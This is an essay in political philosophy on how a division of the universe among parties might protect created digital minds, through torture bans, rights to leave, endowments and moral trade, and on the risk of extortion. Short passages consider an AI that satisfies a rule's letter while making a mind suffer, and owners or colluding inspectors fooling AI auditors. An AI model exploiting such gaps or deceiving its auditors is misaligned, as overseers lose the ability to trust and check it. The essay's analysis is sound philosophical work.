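Brian Barry argues against the tolerant view in *Culture and Equality* (2001). He denies that cultures can have rights. A community may have valid claims, but they come from the interests of its members. He would let people associate on almost any terms, provided they are adults of sound mind and take part voluntarily. This permits much that liberals dislike. Barry doesn't think the state should make the Catholic Church ordain women, for example. But a group can't use freedom of association to justify what it does to children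 or captives, because they never chose to join it.

Kukathas and Barry disagree about whether outsiders may enforce the members' rights. Kukathas's fear of a final authority is a serious concern on Earth, where a state that leaves a group alone can at least claim to be doing nothing. An enforcer that guards only boundaries couldn't claim this, because if the second party sent a fleet to free the simulated people, the enforcer would have to treat the rescue as an attack on the first party's territory and stop it. The settlement would then be protecting the torturer from everyone who might help the victims. Parties that build such an enforcer share some responsibility for what happens inside the territories it protects, unlike distant strangers who have no power to intervene.

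### Where sovereignty ends

John Rawls sets a similar limit in a theory that is otherwise very accommodating to illiberal societies. *The Law of Peoples* (1999) imagines representatives of different peoples choosing principles for their dealings with one another, without knowing how large their people's territory or population is, or how strong their people is. Their principles include a duty not to intervene in one another's affairs and a duty to honour human rights.

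Rawls's human rights are much narrower than the rights of citizens in a liberal democracy. He calls them a special class of urgent rights, such as freedom from slavery and serfdom, liberty of conscience (though not necessarily equal liberty), and the security of ethnic groups from mass murder. He invents a Muslim country, Kazanistan, that reserves its high offices for Muslims but tolerates other religions and consults its minorities. Rawls argues that liberal peoples should accept Kazanistan as a member in good standing of the Society of Peoples. In his view, respecting human rights is enough to protect a decent society from forceful intervention, and a state that violates them loses that protection.

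In a footnote, Rawls discusses a case close to the first party's galaxy. He imagines a developed society that resembles the Aztecs. It threatens no other society, but it keeps its lower class as slaves and holds the younger ones ready for human sacrifice. Rawls would begin by persuading its rulers that they can't take part in a system of cooperation while they treat people this way. If the abuses are egregious and sanctions fail, he thinks force is justified.

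The gradual part of this approach would be hard to reproduce in space. Sanctions would have little effect on a galaxy that needs nothing from outside, and warnings from other galaxies would arrive far too late. An enforcer already there could still warn the first party before acting, but would have few ways to apply pressure short of force. Rawls also writes about peoples, which have institutions and some shared idea of justice. A single owner with a billion prisoners is not a people, and has an even weaker claim to be left alone than the Aztec-like state.

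### What a short list leaves out

A territory could obey both of AI 2040's rules and still be terrible. Some readers of the scenario objected to giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. One of them argued that rules against slavery and torture are far from enough to prevent the loss of everything valuable those galaxies might have contained.

Another reader defended the short list by comparing it with religious toleration. Europeans once fought wars over doctrines that each side regarded as a matter of salvation, and agreeing to tolerate one another turned out better than most of the alternatives. The reader also doubted that settlers would keep the same dogma for more than a few thousand years. But a believer might instruct an AI to keep the family faithful forever, and neighbours might do the same to prove their own devotion. The reader thought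 few people would do this. If many did, the comparison with Europe would fail, because European toleration left people free to change their minds.

The case for leaving each share alone is more convincing about waste than about cruelty. A settlement divides space because the parties disagree about what is valuable, so what one party calls waste is often what another wants most. An enforcer that forbade waste would have to apply a single theory of value to every galaxy, which would leave little point in dividing them. A ban on torture doesn't require this. It protects someone who can object to the treatment, whereas a galaxy of contented people performing pointless rituals may contain nobody who wants to be rescued.

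The baseline rule doesn't cover suffering without a torturer, and this gap is harder to excuse. Thomas Cederborg, commenting on Roko's proposal, imagines Bob, who wishes nobody harm but believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics. Steve is a heretic who lives in another utopia, where Bob's AI can't reach him. The AI therefore creates a mind that Steve would regard as a version of himself. This mind is eager to exist, but its own psychology makes it suffer horribly. Nobody tortures it, so the rule doesn't apply.

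Roko replied that the AIs checking for aggression need not be weaker than the Advocates, and that informed consent might help with borderline cases. Cederborg answered that the example already assumes perfect enforcement, so the problem is the rule itself, and a cleverer AI would find another gap after humans had closed this one. Cederborg would rather give people influence over whether an AI adopts goals that concern them. A ban on extreme suffering, whatever its cause, would cover Steve's double, and Forethought's wording comes close to this except for its astronomical threshold. Supporters of a short list therefore have good reason to ban extreme suffering itself as well as the acts that inflict it, although an enforcer would then have to judge how minds feel as well as what others do to them.

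One reader made the opposite complaint, that the list is too modest for an AI capable of enforcing it. If AI becomes wise enough to settle what counts as torture, it could probably solve most of moral philosophy soon afterwards, and the parties could use its conclusions to negotiate the whole treaty. One of the scenario's authors largely agreed and explained that the team had wanted to describe a concrete outcome, but also conceded that making AI this philosophically competent may be very difficult. If that effort fails, a short list at least depends on fewer answers. Even if it succeeds, a party can understand the AI's arguments and still prefer its own way of life.

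### Keeping the list short

The exchange about religious settlers soon led to a proposal for a third rule, that nobody may make a permanent commitment without some awareness of what they are giving up. The proposal is sensible, and it shows how easily a list of rules grows. Roko expected this growth to be a bigger problem than torturers. People would haggle over rights in one another's utopias, much as, in Roko's view, a few people with leverage now get "diverse" characters put into every video game.

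Human rights law gives this worry some support. The Universal Declaration of 1948 has thirty articles, which extend to social security and paid holidays. Rawls set out to write a minimal list, so he counts only some of these as human rights proper and leaves out those that presuppose particular institutions. Yet he is willing to include Articles 3 to 18, subject to questions of interpretation, and these go well beyond bans on slavery and torture to cover nationality, marriage and the ownership of property.

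Roko suggested letting anyone stop a computation in someone else's utopia by giving up as many resources as it uses. The system would then destroy both sets of resources. Because both sides would lose, they would have a reason to negotiate. Cederborg pointed out that this would not deter people who have more than they need. Ten people who want only a modest life could give up nine of their shares to wipe out nine people they dislike, and live on the tenth. A 55 per cent majority could destroy the other 45 per cent in the same way and keep a tenth of the universe for itself. Letting people stop whatever they dislike by giving up resources is therefore much more dangerous than a fixed ban on torture.

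The parties could instead write the list before launch and make additions very difficult. Forethought warns that a code that is too broad and too rigid could end moral progress, while rogue actors would evade one that is too thin or rewrite one that is too easy to change. If adding a prohibition requires a unanimous vote, a party that wants to torture could veto any later ban, and even a ban that passed would eventually come too late to reach the most distant copies of the enforcer. Both are reasons to include the ban on torture from the start, and to leave out anything the parties would not be willing to enforce permanently.

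A ban on torture would have to be enforced for longer than the other bans. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe has carried the galaxies out of one another's reach, since no galaxy could then invade or destroy another. But it acknowledges that this isolation would do nothing to prevent suffering. People inside an isolated galaxy could still torture one another, so an AI enforcing a ban on torture would have to stay on for as long as there was anyone left to protect.

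## The case for giving rights to minds created inside a territory

A ban on torture protects created minds whether or not they ask for help, but the enforcer has to find each case and decide whether it counts as torture. A mind that has a right can decide for itself that something is wrong and call on the enforcer, which then owes it a specific response. If the people the first party punishes had a right to leave, they could ask to go without having to prove that their treatment was torture.

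A right to leave is most useful against harms that nobody thought to list. Scott Alexander (2014), in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, argues that once a government may forbid indirect harms to society, everyone claims that whatever they dislike is such a harm, and the disputes never end. If people who feel harmed can leave, nobody has to win the dispute. For example, an enforcer wouldn't need to decide when monastic discipline becomes cruel, because it could release any monk who asked.

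The moral argument for including created minds is that when they were created doesn't affect what anyone can do to them. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose a principle of "ontogeny non-discrimination", under which two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. A created mind that matches a signatory in both respects would therefore matter just as much. They add that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment, particularly when one kind of mind is much easier to copy.

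### Reaching the minds

A mind can't use a right it has never heard of. Since the owner of a simulation controls everything its inhabitants see, the enforcer needs a way to communicate with them that the owner can't block. It has to work out which computations are minds, explain the right in terms each mind understands, and stop the owner from punishing anyone who answers. Forethought's nightwatchman would already audit computing, but an audit designed to find superweapons could easily miss minds being held captive.

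The line to the enforcer also has to stay open at all times. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a mind's subjective time is proportional to the speed of its computation. If the first party ran its simulated people a million times faster than ordinary humans, and the enforcer checked on them once a month, the simulated people would live through more than 80,000 years between checks.

The enforcer still has to search, but for minds rather than for suffering. Bostrom and Shulman suggest something like child protection services, because an owner could imprison, copy or kill a digital mind inside a computer without anyone outside noticing. To limit the loss of privacy, the inspector could be a digital mind that sees everything, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and discards its memories of the visit. Minds too simple to understand the offer would need a guardian to act for them, or would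 have to rely on the universal bans.

### The right to leave

Alexander imagines a wizard who reveals an unknown archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Conservative Christians get an island with their own rules, and so do people who want to lose weight but can't resist an open box of donuts. A central government called UniGov stops the islands from invading or polluting one another and lets each community shut out broadcasts it doesn't want. So far, UniGov's mandate is close to boundaries-only.

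UniGov's most important task concerns children. Suppose the Christians have a daughter who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She can walk into a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket to an island that suits her better, and UniGov will destroy the city of anyone who tries to stop her. But an abused child may not know that escape is possible, or may feel that leaving would betray the family. UniGov therefore limits how parents may raise their children, and sends a representative to teach every child a compulsory class about the other islands and how to ask for a way out. The capital accepts anyone, so everyone who leaves has somewhere to go.

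In a cosmic settlement, a refuge for captive minds would have to be nearby, since another galaxy could be millions of light years away. The enforcer could set aside some computing power in each star system for this purpose. Moving there might be easy for a digital mind, because Bostrom and Shulman think that transfer from one computer to another can count as survival. But the owner might keep a backup and restart it, leaving one version of the mind captive after another has been freed. The enforcer would therefore also have to release or erase every saved copy.

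The right might have very little effect on an owner whose companions are happy. It would have more effect on an owner who simulates a medieval village whose inhabitants believe it is real, because the compulsory class would spoil the illusion even if the villagers had no complaints. That owner could hire actors instead. Bostrom and Shulman would allow well-off digital actors to play characters who suffer, as long as the performance doesn't create a second mind inside the actor that really suffers. The owner would then lose only the ability to keep people who don't know they can quit.

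Alexander hopes that the threat of departure will also improve life for those who stay, because a factory owner who loses workers to a better employer has to offer better terms. The threat works poorly when a territory's owner can create a replacement in a second. Unless each departure leaves the owner worse off, the right to leave mostly helps the minds that use it.

Alexander also doubts that many people would use a right to leave. Americans often threaten to move to Canada over politics, but hardly any do, and few even move to another state for its policies, because they have friends, families and jobs where they are. An owner could give created minds much stronger attachments, so an enforcer shouldn't take a low rate of departure as proof that life in a territory is good.

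As Nozick saw, the right to leave gives no protection to a mind whose owner built it never to want to leave. Alexander wants the class to give children a "non-brainwashed" picture of the world, which assumes the child existed before the brainwashing. A mind that has adored its owner from its first moment has no earlier self to appeal to. The enforcer could ask what the mind would choose without its devotion, but it would have to invent that version of the mind, and the answer would depend on the desires it chose to include. Protecting such a mind means limiting how owners may design minds.

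### The right to refuse creation or alteration

A mind cannot refuse to be created before it exists, so the nearest equivalent is to ask it afterwards. Bostrom and Shulman propose that creators should design and treat minds so that they are likely to approve of having come into existence. An enforcer could require this approval before an owner creates many minds of one type. The owner would run a single copy of a new design, the enforcer would ask whether it was glad to exist, and the owner could make more only if it was. The owner would face some delay and occasionally have a design rejected.

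An owner could also easily cheat this test by designing minds that approve of anything. Bostrom and Shulman therefore add that creators should try not to make minds that will probably lead wretched lives, even if those minds would be glad to exist. To apply this second test, the enforcer would have to judge how minds feel, which a right was supposed to make unnecessary.

A right to refuse alteration is easier to apply because somebody already exists who can refuse. Asking the mind after the change isn't enough, since the change might remove any wish to reverse it. As one safeguard, Bostrom and Shulman describe saving the mind's earlier state and letting that version look at the results and approve or veto them. The enforcer would have to keep the saved version where the owner couldn't tamper with it, and the owner could then no longer rewrite a worker who complained.

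This safeguard has at least two problems. The altered mind may want to go on living as it is, and if it has existed for a century, the veto would undo all of that life. The owner could also avoid the rule by deleting the worker and creating a more compliant one, which alters nobody. A right against alteration therefore needs a right against deletion as well, and even with both, owners could still design the replacement as they liked.

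### Minds built to serve

In *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, Chomanski (2023) defends much of that freedom on liberal grounds. Chomanski imagines artificial persons whose strongest desire is to serve human beings in harmless ways. The desire is about as strong as the human desire to eat and drink, so they can resist it only with great effort, and satisfying it makes them very happy. Chomanski accepts that building them may well be immoral but argues that the state should generally not punish the people who do it.

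One of Chomanski's arguments relies on the non-identity problem, a puzzle about whether an act can harm someone who would not otherwise have existed. This servant would not exist if the programmer hadn't built it. So if its life is worth living, it is hard to say that being created made it worse off, and a law that exists only to prevent harm would give no grounds for intervening.

Chomanski also argues that punishment would be excessive even if the servants are harmed. He describes a farming couple who have a son only so that he can work on the farm, and who raise him to be obedient. In a second version, they genetically engineer him to be obedient and to enjoy farm work. A neighbour who kidnapped the couple and locked them in a barn for a year would be going much too far. Criminal law ultimately depends on the same kind of force, so Chomanski concludes that legal punishment would also go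 too far. Critics could instead refuse to deal with the couple or try to persuade people that they are wrong.

But Ronald's parents would let him leave if he wanted to, so the example supports freedom of design only where there is also a right to leave. The enforcer also might not need to lock anyone up. Chomanski argues that even if the state used a milder penalty, such as withdrawing a licence, anyone who ignored it would eventually face force. But an enforcer that controlled access to computing power could refuse to run a prohibited design. The owner would then lose some control over their property, which is a much smaller loss than a year in a barn.

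Another objection to creating willing servants appeals to the philosopher Joel Feinberg's "right to an open future", which limits how far parents may decide a child's life in advance. Feinberg thinks infants help shape themselves because they are born with temperaments and potential talents. Chomanski answers that an artificial person may have no character apart from its design, so its designer would have nothing to override.

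This is a good reply for a mind written from scratch, but it doesn't work for one copied from a human, which already has a whole character. Turning such a copy into a devoted servant is more like another of Chomanski's examples, in which a professor slips a mind-control pill into a student's water to make her choose an academic career. He allows that a forceful response might seem justified in that case. A settlement could likewise let owners write new characters but forbid them to overwrite existing ones.

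Chomanski makes a possible exception for extreme servility. One of his examples, from the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, is a servant who would gladly die to spare its owner a 1 per cent risk of death. Schwitzgebel and Garza blame the creators of such beings for giving them so little self-respect. Chomanski doubts that any law could put the threshold in the right place. If dying for 1 per cent of an owner's welfare is too servile, is dying for 10 per cent, or 50? He would keep the law vague and let each community interpret it. In a territory with one signatory, however, the community would consist of the owner and the minds the owner designed, so the settlement itself would have to set the limit.

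Most servants would probably be less extreme. In the discussion under his proposal for private utopias, Roko predicted that most people would want to fill their utopia with other people and put themselves at the top. His example was Reedspacer, a lonely man who wants a volcano lair full of "catgirls". They agree to live there, although existing only as one man's concubines is far from the best life for them. Roko called this a form of consensual harm. He hesitated to forbid it because that would leave Reedspacer playing video games alone and deprive the catgirls of lives they would have enjoyed.

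The non-identity problem counts against the second half of that worry. If creating a servant can't harm it because it would not otherwise exist, then declining to create it can't harm it either. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible could still regret that the servant never lives, but the same resources could support other happy minds. Reedspacer could also have companions who share his tastes and have friends and plans of their own, and he would lose only the guarantee that they stay.

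Roko's preferred limit was informed consent, perhaps with a check on how much of a mind's life is miserable. Bostrom and Shulman think consent is not a reliable safeguard, even for AIs as capable as human adults, because someone may engineer the AIs to consent. The safeguard can also fail without a sinister designer, if one unusually compliant mind copies itself to meet the demand for compliant workers.

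Suppose only one worker in a million will accept wages that barely pay for its own computing. Thirty doublings turn that worker into more than a billion copies, all of which consent to those wages, and the other 999,999 workers must match their terms or lose their jobs. Bostrom and Shulman warn that this could produce an enormous exploited underclass, but they don't think it is generally wrong to design an AI with specific motivations. Their position suggests that a settlement should regulate how many such minds an owner makes and how they live, but not most choices about their personalities.

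### The right to resources, and the copying problem

A digital mind that leaves a territory with nothing has no computer to run on, so unless somebody supports it, using its right to leave would end its existence. A right to hold resources would let it own computing power and energy. It would also give the territory's owner a reason to treat minds well, since the owner would lose resources whenever one left. The enforcer would have to keep a register of property, stop the owner from taking anything back, and decide how much each departing mind gets.

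The most generous rule would give each leaver as much as each signatory. Suppose *N* parties have equal shares, and one of them creates *k* loyal minds, all of whom leave. That party and its loyal minds then together hold (*k* + 1)/(*N* + *k*) of everything.

| Parties | Leavers created by one party | That party's share before | Combined share of the party and its leavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 billion | 50 per cent | 99.9999999 per cent |
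| 1,000 | 1 billion | 0.1 per cent | 99.9999 per cent |
| 10 billion | 1 billion | One ten-billionth | About 9 per cent |
| 10 billion | 1 trillion | One ten-billionth | About 99 per cent |

If every party did this equally, their relative positions would not change, but they would have created a vast number of minds that nobody wanted for their own sake, and each mind would have a tiny share. A reader of *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* raised the same problem for a plan to distribute space in stages. People could clone themselves before each stage, or quickly produce offspring who shared their aims, perhaps in secret.

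Elections and welfare systems are both vulnerable to people who can create large numbers of minds. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. They also see a plausible case for giving everybody at least one quadrillionth of the accessible universe. If the parties extended that guarantee to created minds, a quadrillion of them would use up everything, and ten billion people could reach that number by creating 100,000 minds each.

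But giving a billion more minds the right to leave, or to refuse alteration, would not reduce anyone else's right to do the same. The enforcer would have more work, but nobody would have to give up a share or a vote. Bostrom and Shulman rely on a similar distinction when they suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegal mass copies even if the copies have the same moral status as everyone else. The copying problem is therefore a reason to be careful with shares and votes, but a much weaker objection to the other rights.

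### Who pays for a new mind

*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* suggests counting all clones of someone as one entity, so an owner who made a billion copies of themselves would still have one share. The rule doesn't cover offspring who differ from their creator but want the same things, although the paper says a ban on forced alignment might. The rule would also be harsh on copies who did nothing wrong. If an owner copied a prisoner a billion times and all the copies escaped, each would get a billionth of a share, even if they had spent centuries apart and become very different people.

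A better solution is to require owners to set aside part of their own territory for each new mind before running it. If each mind received one ten-millionth of an original territory, an owner who created a thousand minds would give up 0.01 per cent, and one who created ten million would give up everything. The owner in the table could therefore never create a billion. The other parties would lose nothing, however many minds left. Creators would gain nothing from minds that left but stayed loyal, because those minds would take only what the creator already had. Votes could work similarly if new minds had to share their creator's vote.

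In Archipelago, Alexander worries about people who take advantage of a community, such as parents who use an island's excellent schools and move away before they have to pay the taxes that fund the schools. UniGov would charge such people extra. Alexander recognises that a woman who fled the Christians might object to subsidising them, so he suggests that she pay UniGov instead. Charging created minds for leaving would be worse, because an owner could trap them with a debt for their own creation, which they never requested.

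An endowment also needs protection from the mind that receives it, because a servant who adores its owner might hand everything back on the first day. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* proposes that for a thousand years nobody should be able to sell, lease or borrow against their share of space. It cites Russia's voucher privatisation, in which ordinary people received shares in state companies and largely sold them cheaply, so that within a decade a few people controlled the companies. The same restriction would keep a servant's endowment available in case it ever wanted to leave. It would also block a gift that the servant sincerely wanted to make, but preserving the servant's ability to leave seems more important.

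Requiring an endowment wouldn't guarantee a new mind a good life, since a rich owner could pay it and still treat the mind badly until it left. Bostrom and Shulman want to regulate reproduction directly, partly because firms and states that create minds may lack a parent's sympathy for them. The enforcer might then have to approve every new mind, which is a much larger task than collecting endowments and answering calls for help.

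Some people would prefer that nobody create such minds. *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds* discusses a declaration by the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The declaration opposes legal personhood for AI systems and also opposes designing systems that would deserve it. If everyone obeyed the second rule, no such minds would exist to be exploited or used to claim extra shares. But if an owner disobeyed it, the first rule would leave the resulting minds without rights against that owner. A settlement could keep the rule on design and drop the one on personhood, so that minds created illegally could still leave with part of their creator's territory.

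## The case for leaving limits to contracts between the parties

Bans and rights bind every party, including one that would have given up the forbidden practice in a trade. A middle position leaves internal protection to private contracts. The settlement has no rules about what a party does inside its own share, but parties may trade for restraint from one another, and the enforcer upholds those agreements. In the opening case, the second party could offer energy, star systems, or a change in its own galaxy in exchange for the first party's agreement to stop punishing simulated people.

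Leaving limits to contracts appeals to people who distrust universal moral codes. A contract needs only a definition of cruelty that its signatories accept, so nobody has to choose one for the whole universe. A party that agrees to limits on its own share also gets something in return, so it has less reason to cheat. And since outsiders must give up resources to obtain a limit, they will probably save them for practices that really horrify them and tolerate a neighbor's harmless religion.

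### Trading across a moral disagreement

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as trade that becomes possible because the parties' moral views differ. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty but eats meat because it's convenient. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will start giving 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Neither changes the other's mind, but each makes a small sacrifice for a result they consider much more important.

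Pelc's *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* describes an even simpler exchange, in which each side gives up something the other objects to. A vegetarian gives up proprietary software for a year, and a campaigner for open-source software gives up meat.

The parties to a settlement could do the same. Suppose the second party employs digital actors to mock the first party's god, and the first party has a practice that the second objects to. Each would give up 4 units of resources to keep its own practice and 10 units to end the other's. A deal to stop both practices would therefore leave each party 6 units better off, but each would gain even more by breaking the deal while the other kept to it.

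Ord uses "factual trust" to mean confidence that the other side is doing what it promised. On Earth, Victoria and Paul could put money in escrow and forfeit it if they cheated. Distance makes this trust much harder to establish. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, points out that a galaxy's inhabitants could destroy inspectors sent by their trading partners, who might never be able to prove it. One of his solutions is to settle every galaxy with a mixture of factions that can keep each other in check. The nightwatchman's contract service would provide this check without mixing factions, since a copy of the nightwatchman would already be in each galaxy.

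Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) expects other obstacles to shrink too. Superintelligent AI could make contracts "iron-clad", and huge numbers of AI delegates could search for deals that human negotiators would never have time to find.

People may still refuse to trade over something they hold sacred. Pelc asked 2,244 Americans to imagine that they were about to give $100 to a political cause and that a stranger was about to give $100 to the opposing one. The two donors could instead agree to send both sums to a charity they both liked. 86.2 per cent accepted when the causes were the Democrats and the Republicans, and 73 per cent accepted when they were opposing sides of the abortion debate. But people with stronger views were less willing, and so were people who had just read about vote trading in Congress. The donations were also imaginary, and redirecting one is very different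 from bargaining with someone who tortures people.

Tomasik notes that offering people money to compromise on a sacred value can make them less willing to do so, though they may accept another sacred value in return. If so, the second party might do better by offering to dismiss its actors than by offering a star system.

### What a contract can do that a ban can't

Contracts can reduce suffering that the parties could never agree to forbid. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, competing for control of the future with animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in those ecosystems. If each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning everything and values victory at 100, each can expect 50. But the ecologists care more about large animals and the diversity of species than about the number of insects. So the two sides could agree to eliminate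 about 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and to replace some of the others with robots that don't suffer. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this outcome at about 60.

A universal ban on suffering in the wild would give the ecologists nothing, and they would presumably fight it. A contract lets both sides look for the smallest sacrifice that would prevent most of the harm. Tomasik's other example is a company that trains its robots with a very effective algorithm that makes them suffer. After a long political fight, the company is allowed to keep using the algorithm, but only where it can show an ethics committee a clear need. A similar contract between the owners of two galaxies could prevent most of the suffering in one of them while its owner gives up little.

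What an owner would demand for giving up the right to be cruel depends on how the owner's wants grow with resources. An owner who treats cruelty as a hobby might be satisfied with a little of it, and would give up the rest of the right for little in return. An owner who wants every star to power more punishment might demand almost a whole galaxy. Forethought warns that compromise is least promising when both parties want as much as possible of their own very specific good, unless one use of the resources can satisfy both. There is no obvious compromise between maximising someone's punishment and preventing it.

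### Cheaper galaxies for owners who accept audits

A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies*, an essay that doubts whether property rights will survive advanced AI, suggests making the price of a galaxy depend on the limits its buyer accepts. Full ownership includes the power to hide everything that happens there, which could include torture simulations, so other people would demand an enormous premium for it. They would charge much less if the owner accepted audits that proved the galaxy wasn't producing much suffering and revealed nothing else. People already accept a similar limit when they buy pets, since they may not torture them.

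Suppose a galaxy costs 100 units with full secrecy and 70 with audits. An owner who has nothing to hide and doesn't much value privacy would accept the audits and save 30 units. Owners who want secrecy would have to pay the full price, and if few of them do, their neighbours may become suspicious and raise it. A rich enough torturer could still pay, so the audits would make secret torture chambers rarer but wouldn't rule them out.

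Another commenter doubted that anyone could run the audits fairly. An owner who controls what the auditor sees can falsify it, and an outsider who controls the audit can use it against the owner. Inspectors from several parties could collude, or make false accusations as a pretext for an attack. The first commenter replied that both sides could approve the design of an AI auditor with the goal of staying neutral and the ability to notice attempts to fool it. The enforcer might fill that role, but the parties would then have to trust it with one more task.

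The discount also assumes that the neighbours are entitled to something before the sale. If every party receives its galaxy for free, with a right to secrecy, the neighbours have to buy the audit from the owner. An owner who would never torture anyone could then charge them for proof of that, and could raise the price by giving them a reason to worry.

### Paying for restraint rewards threats

Extortion is the main objection to leaving cruelty to the market. Suppose a third party has no taste for cruelty but can run a torture simulation at a cost of 2 units, and the second party would pay up to 24 units to prevent it. If nobody were willing to pay, the third party would have no reason to run the simulation. But it announces that it will start the simulation unless the second party pays.

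| What happens | Third party | Second party |
|---|---|---|
| No threat and no simulation | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the second party pays 11 | +11 | −11 |
| Threat, and the second party refuses | −2 | −24 |

The second and third parties would agree on a payment of 11 if they split the gain from a deal equally. Preventing the simulation saves them a total of 26 units, so each ends up 13 better off than in the bottom row. The exact payment hardly matters, because any payment above zero leaves the third party better off than if it had never thought of torture, and the second party gets nothing in return that it didn't have before the threat.

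The third party could also reuse the threat. If a thousand other parties would hate the simulation as much, the third party could demand money from all of them without spending any more on computing. Others would see how well this worked and make threats of their own.

The second party might refuse to pay, since the third party would lose 2 units and gain nothing by carrying out the threat. To make the threat credible, the third party could sign a contract with an accomplice that obliged it to run the simulation unless the payment arrived. An enforcer that upheld every contract would then have to ensure that the torture took place if the second party didn't pay. So even a settlement that relies on contracts needs a rule about which contracts are void.

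Refusing every demand would remove the motive for extortion, but it would also end honest trade. Suppose the first party really enjoys punishing people and values the same simulation at 5 units. Running it would use 2 units, for a net gain of 3, so both sides would be better off if the second party instead gave the first between 3 and 24 units not to run it. But the third party can claim to have the same tastes, and its offer will look the same.

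The parties lack what Ord calls "counterfactual trust". Victoria has to believe that Paul wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, and even Paul can't be sure of that. Ord thinks contract law can't solve this problem, and that it gets worse over long periods because it's harder to know what someone would have done many years later. An enforcer could watch the first party's computers for a billion years without learning what that party would have done if nobody had paid.

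Ord also notes that somebody who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay them to stop. He isn't very worried, because people who believed that such offers made things worse overall would stop making them. This seems too optimistic about extortion. A threatened party that pays gets all the relief, while everyone who might be targeted next shares the harm of encouraging blackmail, so it could know that paying makes the universe worse and still prefer to pay.

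### How much threats could destroy

Forethought regards trade between people with different values as one of the most promising routes to an excellent future. But its essay also concludes that threats could take away most of the value of such a future, or make it worse than extinction. The essay does not estimate how likely this is, and says that its authors have not studied threats in depth. Little has been published on the subject, partly because people who work on it fear that spreading their research would make threats more common.

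Forethought argues that if bad outcomes count for more than good ones, or take far fewer resources to produce, then devoting a small share of resources to carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value. A large share could do so even if good and bad outcomes count equally.

The earlier estimate that one territory in a million might turn to torture concerned failures and people with unusual tastes. If torture can be used for extortion, people with ordinary tastes have a motive for it too. Suppose carrying out threats used 1 per cent of all resources. The suffering would then outweigh everything good elsewhere if each unit of resources spent on it counted more than 99 times as much as a unit spent well. At one territory in a million, it would have to count about a million times as much. Extortionists also have a reason to threaten whatever their targets would find most horrible.

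One per cent could be far too high, because a threat that works is never carried out. Tomasik cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that two states with perfect information should always prefer a negotiated deal to a war. Perfectly informed parties might likewise settle every threat before anyone suffered. But the parties could misjudge each other's resolve, and one that refuses on principle to give in might see the threat carried out.

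Even if every threat succeeded, the resources would go to the wrong people. Forethought suggests that people with the best moral views may be the least willing to threaten others, and so they could lose most of what they own. The second party is easy to threaten because it cares about strangers, while the simulation would be no threat to a party that didn't mind torture. Allowing parties to sell restraint could therefore gradually take control of the universe away from those most likely to protect created minds.

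### Banning the act or banning the threat

If the settlement forbids torture and the enforcer reliably stops it, the outcome in the bottom row of the table can't happen. The third party has nothing to sell, and it loses nothing it wanted for its own sake. The first party does lose, because it enjoys the punishment and gets no compensation for giving it up. That is a drawback of the ban, but without a ban anyone could pretend to be in the first party's position and ask for the same compensation.

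A ban on torture has to be in the original settlement, so that no party ever owns a right to torture that it could sell. Otherwise, each party can demand payment for giving up the right, which could mean ten billion payments if there are ten billion parties. Even parties that would never have used the right would have a reason to exaggerate its value.

This gives self-interested parties a reason to want the ban. Even if the second party doesn't care about justice for simulated people, it might find the thought of their torture unbearable, and it would be safer if no one could use that feeling against it.

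A ban on torture doesn't stop every kind of extortion, though. The second party could threaten to make its actors' performances more insulting unless the first party paid. To prevent every such threat by banning the threatened act, the settlement would have to forbid anything that anybody hated, and the enforcer would be policing harmless religions after all. Torture is a special case because it can do so much harm with so few resources, and because the harm to its victims can justify a ban. To stop other kinds of extortion, the parties would need a rule against the threats themselves.

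Roko favours a rule against threats, arguing that allowing them would recreate most of the bad dynamics of real history. Roko points out that most countries already outlaw threats of force made to obtain resources, and punish them with losses much larger than the possible gain. The penalty would have to be larger if the enforcer missed many threats. Suppose a successful threat brings in 11 units and a detected one brings in nothing. If the enforcer catches half of all threats, a fine of just over 11 units makes extortion unprofitable. If it catches only one in ten, the fine has to exceed 99.

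The enforcer would also have to recognise threats. Without saying anything, the third party could begin building a torture simulation where its neighbours could see it, and wait for an offer. To tell this apart from the first party's sincere cruelty, the enforcer would have to know whether the third party would have built the simulation if nobody could offer it anything to stop. It might inspect the party's plans or even its mind, which is much more intrusive than checking whether torture is taking place.

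Cederborg also argues, in the same discussion, that some people who make threats are happy to carry them out. If the enforcer forbids them to bargain, they will hurt their targets anyway. A rule against threats would stop the third party, which only wants money, but it would leave the first party free to punish whoever it liked. Forethought raises a more general doubt about whether all the parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented the worst threats, and whether such a system would last.

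### Paying to destroy a computation

Roko proposed letting people block a computation by destroying the resources it uses and an equal amount of their own. They could then stop what they hated without anyone's agreement. Roko's aim was partly to protect the settlement. Someone desperate to stop one simulation would have no reason to bring down the whole system if they could stop that simulation within the system's rules by giving up some of their own resources.

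The mechanism would limit extortion in the example. If the 2 units are the resources the simulation uses, the second party could block it by giving up 2 units, so it would never hand over 11. The third party would also lose its 2 units and could no longer count on a profit. It might try again with another simulation, but each attempt would put its own resources at risk.

But the same price applies to every computation, including those that keep a digital person alive. So Cederborg's ten people with modest needs could destroy nine others and lose almost nothing they cared about.

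The ten could also use the mechanism for extortion. Cederborg imagines them telling one person after another to live differently or die. They lose nothing when a victim gives in, so they can continue until they meet nine people who would rather die than obey. The threat is credible because they would be content to carry it out.

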